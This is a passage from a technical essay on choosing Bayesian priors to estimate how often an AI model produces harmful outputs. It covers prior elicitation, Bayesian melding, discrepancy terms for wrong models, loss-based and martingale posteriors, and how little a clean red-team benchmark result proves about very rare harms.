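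Adding a question about counts can determine which Beta distribution to use as the prior. Suppose the expert gives a 1% chance that a single output is harmful and an 80% chance of no harm in 100 outputs. Only one Beta distribution fits both answers, roughly Beta(0.086, 8.5). Under this prior, a single harmful output would raise the chance that the next one is harmful from 1% to 11%. The evaluator can ask whether the expert would really react that strongly and, if not, revisit the first two answers.

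The same limit applies at every setting of a regression. A normal prior on a line's two coefficients has five unknown numbers: two means, two variances and a correlation. If the expert forecasts only single outputs, each setting supplies one number, so the evaluator needs forecasts at five or more settings. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) simulated experts who gave slightly noisy answers of this kind. Recovering a prior accurately took about 15 settings for models with up to five or six coefficients, and a real expert might tire before answering that many questions.

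### Asking about outcomes when there is no formula

Joseph Kadane and colleagues argued in 1980 for asking experts about observable quantities, and gave a method for the normal linear model, in which the outcome is a straight-line function of the inputs plus normal noise. In this model, simple algebra recovers the prior from the expert's forecasts. Suppose the expert forecasts a measurement of the log10 deployed rate with a variance of 1.09. If the measurement error has a variance of 0.09, the remaining variance of 1 must come from uncertainty about m. Kadane and Lara Wolfson continued the argument in a 1998 paper on their experiences with experts.

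Many models have no such algebra. Hartmann and colleagues propose a procedure for these cases:

1. Choose the statistical model and a family of priors, such as normal distributions with unknown means and variances.
2. Divide the possible outcomes at each setting into categories, and ask the expert for the probability of each.
3. For a candidate prior, calculate the probability that the model gives to each category.
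4. Treat the expert's answers as a noisy version of those probabilities, and search for the prior under which the answers are most likely.
5. Report a score for how well the best prior reproduces the answers.

The noise in step 4 follows a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to more than two categories. Its precision is the score in step 5. With n categories, the score is approximately

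(n − 1) / (2 × D)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the expert's. For example, an expert might give probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% to no harmful outputs, a few, and many. A prior that implies 75%, 20% and 5% would score about 110, whereas one that implies 50%, 30% and 20% would score 4.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the procedure on five doctoral students in computer science, who had to supply a prior for a six-parameter model of how boys grow. Some parameters have an ordinary meaning, such as adult height, while others only control the shape of the growth curve. In one condition, the students gave the heights below which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of boys fall at birth and at ages 2.5, 10 and 17.5. In the other, they received an explanation of the model and then described each parameter directly.

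The scores ranged from 6.9 to 17.1 when the students forecast heights, and from 1.2 to 1.5 when they described parameters. All five said that they were more comfortable with forecasts and more confident in the resulting prior. The score favours the forecasting method somewhat, because that method picks its prior to make the score high. A fairer comparison uses an earlier fit of the growth model to real measurements, and here the results depend on the parameter:

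| Parameter | Fit to real data | Means of the priors from forecasts | Means of the priors from direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height (cm) | 174.6 | 174.5, 191.7, 177.1, 174.5, 174.4 | 176.2, 172.7, 174.6, 50.5, 159.7 |
| Height at the growth spurt (cm) | 162.9 | 162.8, 153.7, 148.8, 162.8, 162.6 | 129.1, 129.1, 78.5, 129.1, 121.8 |

On adult height, two of the five students did better when asked directly. On height at the growth spurt, all five did better with forecasts, mostly by a wide margin. This fits the argument for observable quantities quite well. People can give a prior for a parameter that means something to them, and forecasts help most with the others. But there were only five students, and they all knew roughly how tall people are. The instructions also reminded them of typical heights at birth and in adulthood. An expert on AI misuse may know much less about how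 often a new model will cause harm.

Manderson and Goudie (2024), in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, plotted the growth curves that the five priors from forecasts imply and found all five implausible in both shape and width. They doubt that the priors match what the students said, but they can't check because the students' answers are unpublished.

This literature contains little other evidence from human participants. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in their review, *Prior knowledge elicitation*, that a proper test needs many highly qualified participants and may take weeks or months of their time. They also say that few analysts use formal elicitation, which they attribute to limited methods, software that doesn't connect to the usual modelling tools, and a lack of convincing success stories. They acknowledge that some of this diagnosis rests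 on their experience with users of statistical software rather than on direct evidence.

### Different priors with the same forecasts

The main objection to predictive elicitation is that many priors on the parameters can produce the same forecasts. In that case, an expert's answers only partly determine the prior, even if they are precise and the model can reproduce them perfectly.

For the blended models, for example, the evaluator's beliefs about the log10 harm rate were N(−1.5, 0.25) at alpha = 0.3 and N(−5, 1) at alpha = 1. These beliefs specify the forecast at each setting but not the correlation between the two rates. One evaluator might consider the rates independent, while another might expect a model with less harm at 0.3 to also have less at 1, with a correlation of 0.9.

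Suppose a large test at alpha = 0.3 gives a log10 rate of −2.5, so the rate is a tenth of what both evaluators expected. The first evaluator learns nothing about the deployed rate and keeps an estimate of 10 in a million. The second lowers the log10 estimate by 0.9 × (1/0.5) × 1 = 1.8, to −6.8, or 0.16 in a million. Their forecasts were identical at both settings, but their estimates now differ by a factor of about 60.

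Manderson and Goudie studied this problem with a simulation method that works for almost any model. The evaluator supplies a full target distribution for the observable quantity. For each candidate prior, the method draws parameter values, simulates outcomes, and measures the gap between the simulated distribution and the target. One measure of this gap is the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions, averaged over the target. An optimiser then searches for the prior with the smallest gap.

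Repeated runs of the search in three examples produced different priors that matched the target about equally well. In a model of patient survival, the prior reproduced the target closely, but the target determined only a combination of two parameters, not each one separately. In a linear regression where the target described the share of variation that the model explains, the prior on the noise varied widely between runs, even when the match was excellent. In the growth model, the search found two quite different priors for one of the height parameters.

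The first remedy is to fix the prior on the noise using knowledge of how the measurements work. The second is to prefer, among priors that give equally good forecasts, the one that leaves the parameters most uncertain, as measured by the average logarithm of their standard deviations. In the growth example, this brought the answer only slightly closer to being unique.

Preferring wide priors can also go badly wrong. In the blended-model example, the intercept a and slope b are both most uncertain when the correlation between the two log rates is −1, so an evaluator following this rule would choose that correlation. After the surprisingly low result at alpha = 0.3, the evaluator would then have to raise the estimated deployed rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. If the parameters were the two log rates themselves, every correlation would satisfy the rule equally well, because the forecasts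 already fix both standard deviations. The result therefore depends on how the model is written, which is what the evaluator was trying to avoid.

It is safer to ask the expert another question. The evaluator could ask for a range at alpha = 0.5, because its width depends on the correlation. If the relation is a straight line, the standard deviation of the log10 rate there is 0.46 with independent rates, 0.63 with a correlation of 0.9, and 0.07 with a correlation of −1. Or the evaluator could ask how a tenfold surprise at alpha = 0.3 would change the expert's forecast for the deployed model. That question is directly about the correlation, and it describes the step that the analysis will later perform.

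More questions can create the opposite problem, in which no prior in the chosen family fits all the answers. Manderson and Goudie set target distributions for the growth model's heights at ages 2, 8, 13 and 18, but found no prior that matched all four. They concluded that the model was too inflexible. Such a failure may show, before any data arrive, that the model needs a term for its own error. It could also mean that the expert's answers contradict each other, so the evaluator should show the expert the fitted forecasts before concluding that the model is at fault.

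### When parameters and outputs both have priors

Sometimes the evaluator has real information about the parameters, such as fitted slopes for several similar models, as well as a view on the deployed rate. They then have two distributions for the deployed rate, one implied by the parameter information and one from their direct view, and need to decide which to use.

Scientists who work with deterministic simulations often face this question, because they may know something about both the inputs and the outputs. An early method called Bayesian synthesis treated the two as independent and then conditioned on the fact that the simulation connects them. It suffered from the *Borel paradox*, meaning that the answer depended on how the analyst expressed the quantities.

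The paradox arises when one conditions on an event of probability zero. Suppose two sources of information about the deployed rate each give the prior Beta(1, 99), and call the rates p₁ and p₂. Both rates describe the same model, so the evaluator conditions on p₁ = p₂. The natural calculation is to multiply the two densities, which gives a density proportional to (1 − p)^196. This is Beta(1, 197), with a mean of 0.51%.

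A colleague expresses the same priors on the log10 scale and conditions on log10(p₁) = log10(p₂), which is the same event as p₁ = p₂. A density on the log scale equals the density on the ordinary scale times a factor proportional to p. The product of the two densities therefore contains this factor twice, and converting back removes it only once. The colleague gets a density proportional to p × (1 − p)^196, which is Beta(2, 197), with a mean of 1.01%.

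Both people's arithmetic is correct. Two continuous quantities are never exactly equal by chance, so "p₁ = p₂" only has meaning as the limit of "nearly equal". The first calculation keeps pairs whose difference is tiny, and the second keeps pairs whose ratio is close to one. A fixed ratio allows larger differences at high rates, so the second calculation keeps relatively more high-rate pairs.

David Poole and Adrian Raftery introduced *Bayesian melding* in 2000 to avoid this problem. It replaces the product with a weighted geometric average, known as logarithmic pooling. If g(m) is the distribution that the parameter prior implies for the log10 deployed rate, and h(m) is the direct belief, the pooled prior is proportional to

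g(m)^w × h(m)^(1 − w)

for some weight w between 0 and 1. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the pooled prior, that factor appears to the power w + (1 − w) = 1, exactly as it should for a single density. Two copies of Beta(1, 99) now pool to Beta(1, 99) on either scale.

The evaluator then has to carry the pooled prior back to the parameters:

1. Draw many pairs (a, b) from the parameter prior, and calculate m = a + b for each.
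2. Estimate g from the spread of these values.
3. Give each pair a weight of (h(m)/g(m))^(1 − w).
4. Multiply each weight by the likelihood of the real data, and resample the pairs in proportion to the result.

Many parameter priors give the same distribution for the target. Melding selects the one in which pairs with the same deployed rate keep their relative weights from the original parameter prior.

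With the earlier default priors, g is N(0, 26), and the direct belief h is N(−5, 1). Equal weights give a pooled prior of N(−4.8, 1.9). Its standard deviation is 1.4, compared with 1 for the direct belief alone, so including a prior that nobody believed has made the evaluator less certain. Equal weights make sense when both sources contain information of similar quality. If the priors on a and b are only defaults, w should be 0, which keeps the direct belief intact and uses the parameter prior only for what that belief leaves undetermined. Later methods put a prior on w and learn it from data, although some combinations of priors and data can't determine it.

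Melding also needs a parameter prior that covers the right region. If a and b both had the prior N(0, 1), only about 23 of every 10,000 draws would imply a deployed rate below one in 10,000. A few (a, b) pairs would receive most of the weight, and the result would change noticeably from one run to the next.

Even with w = 0 and plenty of draws, the part of the prior that melding fills in may be poor. Under the default priors, if the deployed rate is one in 100,000, the intercept a is N(−0.19, 0.96), which leaves a 42% chance that the line puts the harm rate at alpha = 0 above 100%. The evaluator could remove most of that probability by also stating a belief about the harm rate at alpha = 0.3, as before. For a straight line, a joint belief about two rates determines the whole prior on a and b, so the defaults no longer affect it.

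## How can the estimate allow for a wrong model?

A good prior on the deployed rate doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. Suppose the true log10 harm rate in the blended-model evaluation again follows the invented curve −6 × alpha², so the log10 deployed rate m is −6, or one in a million. The evaluator measures at alpha = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and fits a straight line, which reaches −4.66 at alpha = 1 with a standard error of 0.3. The evaluator's prior is N(−5, 1) on m and flat on the slope.

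When both sources of information are normal, Bayes' rule weights each by the inverse of its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the line gets 1/0.09, or 11.1, so the posterior mean is

(1 × (−5) + 11.1 × (−4.66)) / 12.1 = −4.69

The standard deviation is 1/√12.1, or 0.29. The real value was one standard deviation from the prior mean but is 4.6 from the posterior mean.

More data make this worse. Suppose a better-informed evaluator starts with a correct belief, N(−6, 0.01), and so is 95% sure that the rate is between 0.6 and 1.6 in a million. With 100 times as many outputs, the line's standard error falls to 0.03, and the test, though accurate, moves the evaluator's estimate away from the correct value to −4.77, or 17 in a million.

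### Adding the gap as an unknown

A *discrepancy term* is an explicit unknown for the gap between the model's best answer and reality. Let L be the height that the fitted line would reach at alpha = 1 with unlimited data from the same settings, and δ the gap:

m = L + δ

The calculation above used δ = 0. Suppose the evaluator gives δ the prior N(0, 1), independent of m, which means they are 95% sure that the line is off by less than a factor of about 90 in either direction. The line's result can now differ from m because of measurement error (variance 0.09) and the gap (variance 1), for a total variance of 1.09. The result's weight drops from 11.1 to 0.92, and the posterior for m has a mean of −4.84 and a standard deviation of 0.72.

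The table shows how the result depends on the standard deviation that the evaluator chooses for the gap.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Estimated deployed rate (median) | 95% credible interval | Chance of a rate above one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discrepancy term) | 20 in a million | 5.6 to 75 in a million | 1% |
| 0.3 | 19 in a million | 3.3 to 110 in a million | 3% |
| 1 | 15 in a million | 0.56 to 380 in a million | 12% |
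| 2 | 12 in a million | 0.20 to 670 in a million | 15% |
| Unlimited (the prior alone) | 10 in a million | 0.11 to 910 in a million | 16% |

With a standard deviation of 1, the interval contains the real rate of one in a million. If the developer would release the model only if the chance of a rate above one in 10,000 was below 5%, the discrepancy term would reverse the decision. But the median is still about 15 times too high, so the term makes the evaluator less overconfident without improving the best guess much.

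More outputs would hardly narrow this interval, since even unlimited data at the three settings would only reduce the standard deviation of m from 0.72 to 0.71. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Kennedy and O'Hagan's calibration method, where the discrepancy prior can affect the posterior for the parameters however much data the analyst collects.

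### Choosing a prior for the gap

The prior N(0, 1) on δ is a judgement, but it concerns something observable. Once the evaluator has fixed the settings and the fitting method, L and m are definite numbers that very large tests would reveal. An expert could therefore form a reasoned opinion about δ, for example by looking at earlier models whose harm was common enough to measure at alpha = 1.

The documentation for mogp-emulator, a software toolkit for computer simulations, takes a different view. Its *Discussion* of why analysts need a discrepancy term describes the term as a useful simplification of a very complex difference, and concludes that the term has no true value. That seems right for a random curve meant to represent a simulator's errors everywhere, but less convincing for the gap at a single setting.

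We can learn little about the gap from the measurements alone. The line misses the middle point by 0.16, and if the real relation were exactly quadratic, the gap at alpha = 1 would be 8.4 times that miss, or −1.34. But with enough noise to give the line a standard error of 0.3, this estimate of the gap has a standard error of 1.1. If the relation also had a cubic term, the gap couldn't be calculated from the miss alone. When observations are this scarce, mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of expert assessment recommends relying on experts' beliefs about the discrepancy.

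Kennedy and O'Hagan's original method allows for a gap at every input. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) writes it as

y(x) = η(x; θ) + δ(x) + ε(x)

where y(x) is the observation at input x, η is the simulator's output with parameters θ, and ε is noise. The function δ usually has a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over whole curves in which the gaps at nearby inputs are similar. The analyst chooses how fast this similarity fades with distance. Under a common formula, the correlation between the gaps at two inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). If ℓ is 0.3, the gaps at alpha = 0.7 and alpha = 1 have a correlation of 61%, but if ℓ is 0.1, it is only 1%.

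Without restrictions on δ(x), the data can't separate it from the parameters. Li and Xiong point out that for any parameter value, some discrepancy function makes the fit exact. For example, a line with slope −5 and a discrepancy of 5 × alpha − 6 × alpha² reproduces the invented curve exactly, and so does a line with slope −6 and a discrepancy of 6 × alpha − 6 × alpha². In a simple example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that adding a discrepancy term was enough to give correct predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter values only when the prior on the discrepancy was realistic.

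Li and Xiong's own method sets the average gap over chosen ranges of the input to a value based on prior knowledge, or to zero if there is none. They report that it accurately predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data. The parameters in their mirror model are physical quantities, so better estimates of them can improve predictions at every temperature. The slope b doesn't correspond to a physical quantity, so this success is only weak evidence that the method would work for blended models.

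### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

A discrepancy term adds to the model. Other methods need less of a model, or none. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, define the target as the value θ that minimises an average loss over the population. With the loss |θ − x|, for example, the target is the median, and with (θ − x)² it is the mean. The evaluator puts a prior π(θ) directly on the target and updates it with

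π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) × exp(−w × Σ l(θ, xᵢ))

where l is the loss and w is a positive number called the *learning rate*. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood and w is 1, this is the ordinary Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues justify the formula by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. The evaluator looks for a distribution that gives a low expected loss on the data but stays close to the prior. Updating on two observations in turn must give the same result as updating on both together. They prove that this requirement forces the evaluator to measure closeness to the prior with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Minimising the sum of the expected loss and this divergence then gives the formula.

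In the talk *From General Bayesian updating to Martingale Posteriors and back again*, Holmes (2025) notes that it is not easy to translate beliefs about a target into a prior on a model's parameters. Loss-based updating makes the translation unnecessary, because only the target needs a prior.

In an invented test with 20 prompts and five outputs per prompt, one prompt produces harm all five times and the others never do. The evaluator wants to estimate p, the average harm rate over the population of prompts, and uses the loss −ln(p) for a harmful output and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. This is the ordinary binomial model written as a loss, so it still targets the average harm rate. With a uniform prior and a weight w on the loss, the posterior is Beta(1 + 5w, 1 + 95w).

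With w = 1, the posterior is Beta(6, 96). Its 95% interval, from 2.2% to 11.2%, is too narrow because the posterior counts every prompt five times. With w = 0.2, the posterior is Beta(2, 20), the same much wider one as in the earlier test of 20 independent outputs. The learning rate w sets how much information each output carries, and the loss function doesn't determine w.

The right value of w is obvious here because outputs from the same prompt always agree, but in real tests they agree only partly. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose w, such as matching the posterior to a standard confidence interval or asking how many observations the prior is worth, but recommend none in particular. Holmes later helped develop a method that repeatedly reweights the data at random, finds the best θ each time, and sets w so that the posterior's spread is similar to that of these θ values.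 Even so, the talk describes choosing w as hard, especially when the target consists of several numbers.

*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that without a suitable w, the posterior loses its meaning as a set of probabilities. Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, add that a loss-based posterior generally has little practical use unless its target is a meaningful quantity in the real process. A harm rate is such a quantity.

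### Correcting the width of the posterior

The *sandwich* method keeps the wrong model but estimates from the data how much the result would vary between repeated tests. For a single parameter, the variance of the estimate is approximately

n × B / A²

n is the number of independent units, which in the invented test are the 20 prompts. A is the second derivative of the total log-likelihood at its peak, and measures how sharp the peak is. B is the average squared first derivative of the units' individual log-likelihoods at that same point, and measures how much the units differ. With several parameters, the formula becomes n × A⁻¹BA⁻¹.

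In the test with 20 prompts, the estimated harm rate is 5%, A is −2,105 and B is 526. The sandwich formula gives a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which assumes the model is correct and uses −1/A as the variance, gives only 2.2 points. So the sandwich formula corrects for the repeated outputs without a learning rate, as long as the evaluator knows that prompts are the independent units.

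The economist Ulrich Müller studied a normal posterior with this variance, centred on the best-fitting parameter. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, went further and treated B as unknown too, with its own prior. They simulated a regression in which the noise grew with the input but the model assumed it was constant. With 500 observations, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true slope only 68% of the time, while the sandwich versions did so 93% to 94% of the time.

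With ten observations, intervals from the versions that used a single estimate of B contained the slope only 65% to 69% of the time. Averaging over the uncertainty in B raised this to 87% with a flat prior on the regression coefficients and 95% with an informative one. But Hoff and Wakefield had centred the informative prior on the correct values, so the higher figure reflects accurate prior knowledge and may not hold when the prior is wrong.

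The method allows a prior on the target if the best-fitting parameter equals the target, as it does for an average harm rate. It is a poor choice for rare harms because it relies on a normal approximation. In the test with 20 prompts and a flat prior, it would reproduce the textbook error bar, which extends below zero even though a harm rate cannot be negative.

### An informative prior on one summary

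An evaluator could instead choose a model flexible enough to include something close to the real process. Hoff and Wakefield warn that the larger a model is, the harder it is to find a prior that represents anyone's beliefs. An evaluator may have a firm opinion about the average harm rate but none about the hundreds of other numbers in such a model.

Kessler, Hoff and Dunson (2012), in *Marginally Specified Priors for Nonparametric Bayesian Estimation*, offer a way to use the one opinion without inventing the rest. Let f be everything the flexible model describes, such as a whole curve, and θ a summary of f, such as its height at one point. The evaluator starts from a default prior π₀(f), which induces some distribution p₀(θ) on the summary. If their actual belief about the summary is p₁(θ), the new prior is

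π₁(f) = π₀(f) × p₁(θ) / p₀(θ)

This replaces the induced belief about θ with the evaluator's own belief, p₁, and keeps the distribution of everything else given θ unchanged. The result is the closest prior to the default, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all priors with the belief p₁ about θ. Bayesian melding uses the same reweighting formula when it gives no weight to the belief about the target induced by the parameter prior, but here the formula is applied to a much larger model.

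In one example, Kessler and colleagues use a survey of 40,769 people, classified by gender, citizenship, language, type of job and means of travel to work, which gives a table with 1,152 cells. A uniform prior over all possible tables implies a 95% probability that the share of men is between 47% and 53%, even though it sounds uninformative. They could make the standard prior agree with known shares for each variable, but that also affected how the variables relate to one another, and its estimates of those relations were poor at every sample size from 100 to 40,000. The new prior estimated the shares about as well as this adjusted prior, and the relations about as well as an uninformative prior.

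In the other example, on the Old Faithful geyser, a standard prior with information about means and variances hid the two separate clusters in the data, while the new prior kept both clusters using the same information. The prior information was accurate in both examples, and exactly right on average in the survey, so these are favourable tests.

The practical difficulty is computing p₀(θ), which usually requires simulation. As with melding, simulation works only if the default gives reasonable probability to the values of θ that the evaluator considers plausible. Independent uniform priors on the harm rates of 100 prompts would not do this for an evaluator who believes the average rate is near 1%, but a hierarchical model could. If the default rules out a value of θ, the method can't restore it.

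### Starting from predictions

The most radical alternative is to stop putting priors on parameters. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that uncertainty about a population comes from the observations not yet made. An evaluator who had observed the whole population could calculate the harm rate directly. Their method therefore requires a rule that predicts the next observation from the previous ones. They favor this approach partly because predictions concern observables, so nobody has to express beliefs about parameters that may have no real-world meaning.

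The calculation is called *predictive resampling*. Suppose one of 20 outputs, each from a different prompt, is harmful, and the evaluator predicts that the next output will be harmful with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r of the n outputs so far are harmful.

1. Draw the next output. At the start, it is harmful with probability 2/22.
2. Add it to the record and recalculate the probability.
3. Continue until the share of harmful outputs has settled down.
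4. Go back to the original 20 outputs and repeat the whole process many times.

The distribution of the final shares across runs is the *martingale posterior* for the harm rate. For this rule, it is Beta(2, 20), the same as the posterior under a uniform prior. To estimate the share of harmful replies in a finite deployment, the evaluator can stop each run when it reaches the size of the deployment.

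The prediction rule must make the sequence of predictions a martingale, meaning that the probability-weighted average of the possible next predictions equals the current prediction. Here the current prediction is 2/22. It becomes 3/23 after a harmful output and 2/23 after a harmless one, and the weighted average of these is again 2/22. A rule without this property could make simulated harm rates drift up or down with no new evidence.

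*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) describes the method as prior-free, meaning that it uses no explicit prior on the parameter. When outputs are classed only as harmful or harmless, the difference between this and using a prior can be mostly one of wording. Replacing the earlier rule with (r + 1)/(n + 100), for example, gives exactly the posterior under a Beta(1, 99) prior. By de Finetti's theorem, any prediction rule that makes the order of the outputs irrelevant corresponds to some prior on the harm rate. Fong and colleagues also allow rules under which the order matters, and they accept that the choice of rule is subjective.

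The simplest rule sets the probability that the next output is harmful to r/n, the share of outputs that have been harmful so far. This gives the *Bayesian bootstrap*, and in the example its 95% interval is 0.1% to 17.6%. But if none of the 20 outputs had been harmful, every simulated output would be harmless too, and the evaluator would be certain that the harm rate is zero.

Holmes also notes that an evaluator who builds the rule after seeing the data may use the same data twice, and that any bias in the rule can carry over to the target. Fong and colleagues describe the effect of a wrong model in their framework as an open question, so avoiding an explicit prior doesn't guarantee protection from misspecification.

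### Back to the deployed model

All these methods can help estimate an average over a population that the evaluator can sample. The deployed model in the running example is a different case, because none of the outputs come from alpha = 1.

A loss-based update can still produce a number if the evaluator uses the squared distance between the measured log rates and a line as the loss, and defines the target as the line's height at alpha = 1. As the data grow, the posterior would then concentrate on −4.66. The 2019 paper on Gibbs posteriors, another name for loss-based posteriors, uses them to calibrate simulators for extrapolation, but predictions beyond the data still depend on the simulator. A sandwich correction has the same limitation, because it changes the posterior's width but not the line.

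Predictive resampling needs a rule for outputs at alpha = 1, and the measurements don't provide one. Simulating endless outputs at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would settle only the rates at those settings. *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, a response to Fong and colleagues, makes a related objection to the framework's assumption that infinite data leave no uncertainty. This assumption fails in some regressions, for instance when the analyst keeps adding higher-order polynomial terms as the data grow.

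A marginally specified prior can extrapolate, because the summary can be m itself and the flexible model links m to the tested settings. Suppose the evaluator allows quadratic curves, gives m a N(−5, 1) prior, and gives the coefficient of alpha² a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 4.5. For a quadratic, the second prior is equivalent to the earlier N(0, 1) prior on the gap. If the measurements fall exactly on the invented curve, with the same standard errors as before, the posterior for m has mean −5.16 and standard deviation 0.62, which corresponds to a median of 6.9 in a million and a 95% interval from 0.41 to 115 in a million.

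This is closer to the real rate than the estimate with the simple discrepancy term, because the quadratic model also uses the slight bend in the measurements. But the improvement depends on the real relation being quadratic. If the curve flattened just before alpha = 1, the same bend would push the estimate in the wrong direction. An evaluator who can't rule that out should allow more kinds of curve, and with only three settings the posterior for m would then move back towards the prior.

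## How much does the prior decide when no harm has been seen?

A safety test often ends with no harmful outputs. If the evaluator sampled the deployed model directly, there is no line to extrapolate, and the prior is placed directly on the harm rate p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model gives one reply to each request, and the 520 replies are independent and all harmless.

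Three evaluators analyse this result with different priors. The first uses the uniform prior, and the second uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and Niemi, 2022) reviews priors whose intervals contain the true value about as often as they should, and includes the Jeffreys prior among its defaults. The third evaluator uses a log-uniform prior from one in 100 million to 1, which gives every factor of ten the same probability, so a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is as likely as a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000.

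With the first two priors, the usual Beta update gives Beta(1, 521) and Beta(½, 520½). With the log-uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^520 / p.

| | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, before the test, of a rate below 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 95% upper bound on the rate after the test | 0.57% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Expected harmful outputs in the next million | 1,900 | 960 | 170 |
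| Chance of no harm in the next million, before the test | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 22% |
| Chance of no harm in the next million, after the test | 0.05% | 2% | 35% |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of six, and the chances of a million harmless outputs differ by a factor of nearly 700. The test is strong evidence against rates well above 1%, but it does almost nothing to distinguish between the lowest rates. A clean result has a 95% chance if the rate is one in 10,000 and a 99.999% chance if it is one in 50 million, so seeing one hardly changes the evaluator's relative belief in those two rates.

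A prior placed on the harm rate still influences the estimate, but people can argue about which prior to use. The uniform prior is again hard to defend for a safety-trained model, because it gives only a 0.1% chance that the harm rate is below 0.1%. The log-uniform prior is more believable, but its lower limit is arbitrary. Moving that limit from one in 100 million to one in a trillion raises the chance of no harm in the next million outputs from 35% to 64%.

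More clean outputs lower all three bounds but don't make them agree. After 100,000 clean outputs, the bounds are 30, 19 and 8 in a million. A single harmful output brings the evaluators much closer to agreement, because it is evidence against very low rates, while the clean outputs are evidence against high ones. With one harmful output in 520, their bounds are 0.91%, 0.75% and 0.57%.

Leaving out the prior doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the observed failure rate by the number of queries. After a clean test, this would predict zero failures at any volume. The standard non-Bayesian upper bound is more useful. For 520 clean outputs, Kaur gives it as 0.57%, or one in 174, which is almost exactly the bound from the uniform prior. But this bound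 means only that a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, and it doesn't give the probability that the rate is higher.

### How much evidence a clean result contains

Kaur separates the evidence in a clean result from the prior by comparing two possible harm rates, an elevated rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one. For n independent outputs with no harm, it is

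Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ to get the posterior odds. With n = 520, p₁ = 0.1% and p₀ = 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. An evaluator who began with even odds would still give the elevated rate a 44% chance. If the rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, Λ is 0.07, and that chance falls to 7%.

Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the *evidential ceiling* of the test. Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean outputs that an evaluator needs for a given shift. Kaur's figures compare each elevated rate with a rate half as high:

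| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so existing sets can provide good evidence about harms near 1% but little about harms near 0.01%. If N is the largest number of independent outputs that an evaluator can afford, and the acceptable rate is c times the elevated one, a clean result can shift the odds by a factor τ only for elevated rates above about

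ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − c))

With N = 100,000 and c = ½, the boundary for halving the odds is about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this boundary, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The boundary also depends on c. It would fall to one in 144,000 if the acceptable rate were zero, and rise to about one in 14,000 if the acceptable rate were 90% of the elevated one, because it takes more data to tell similar rates apart.

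The prior matters again when an evaluator decides how large a shift is enough. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds of the elevated rate are O, Kaur's rule requires Λ to be at most 1/(L × O). With L = 100 and even odds, the limit is 0.01, which takes 915 clean outputs to reach when the elevated rate is 1%. An evaluator who began with odds of 1 to 9 would need 478.

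All these numbers are calculated as if the trials were independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound under a uniform prior would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide and prefers a model that represents the correlation directly.

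The correction can be much larger when people do the testing. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has carried out one trial by Kaur's count, but that trial can be strong evidence. For example, if an expert would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark outputs do at the 0.1% rate. If the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure cuts the odds by only a third. Interpreting a failed attack therefore requires success rates against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

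### Where a defensible prior could come from

An evaluator can start with the record of earlier models. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that people who certify critical systems often rely on claims such as "proven-in-use". For language models, the predecessor's rate can be a fair guide to familiar kinds of misbehaviour, since it predicted about as well as the OpenAI team's simulation of GPT-5.4. It is a poor guide to harms the predecessor wasn't capable of, which are often the ones that worry evaluators most.

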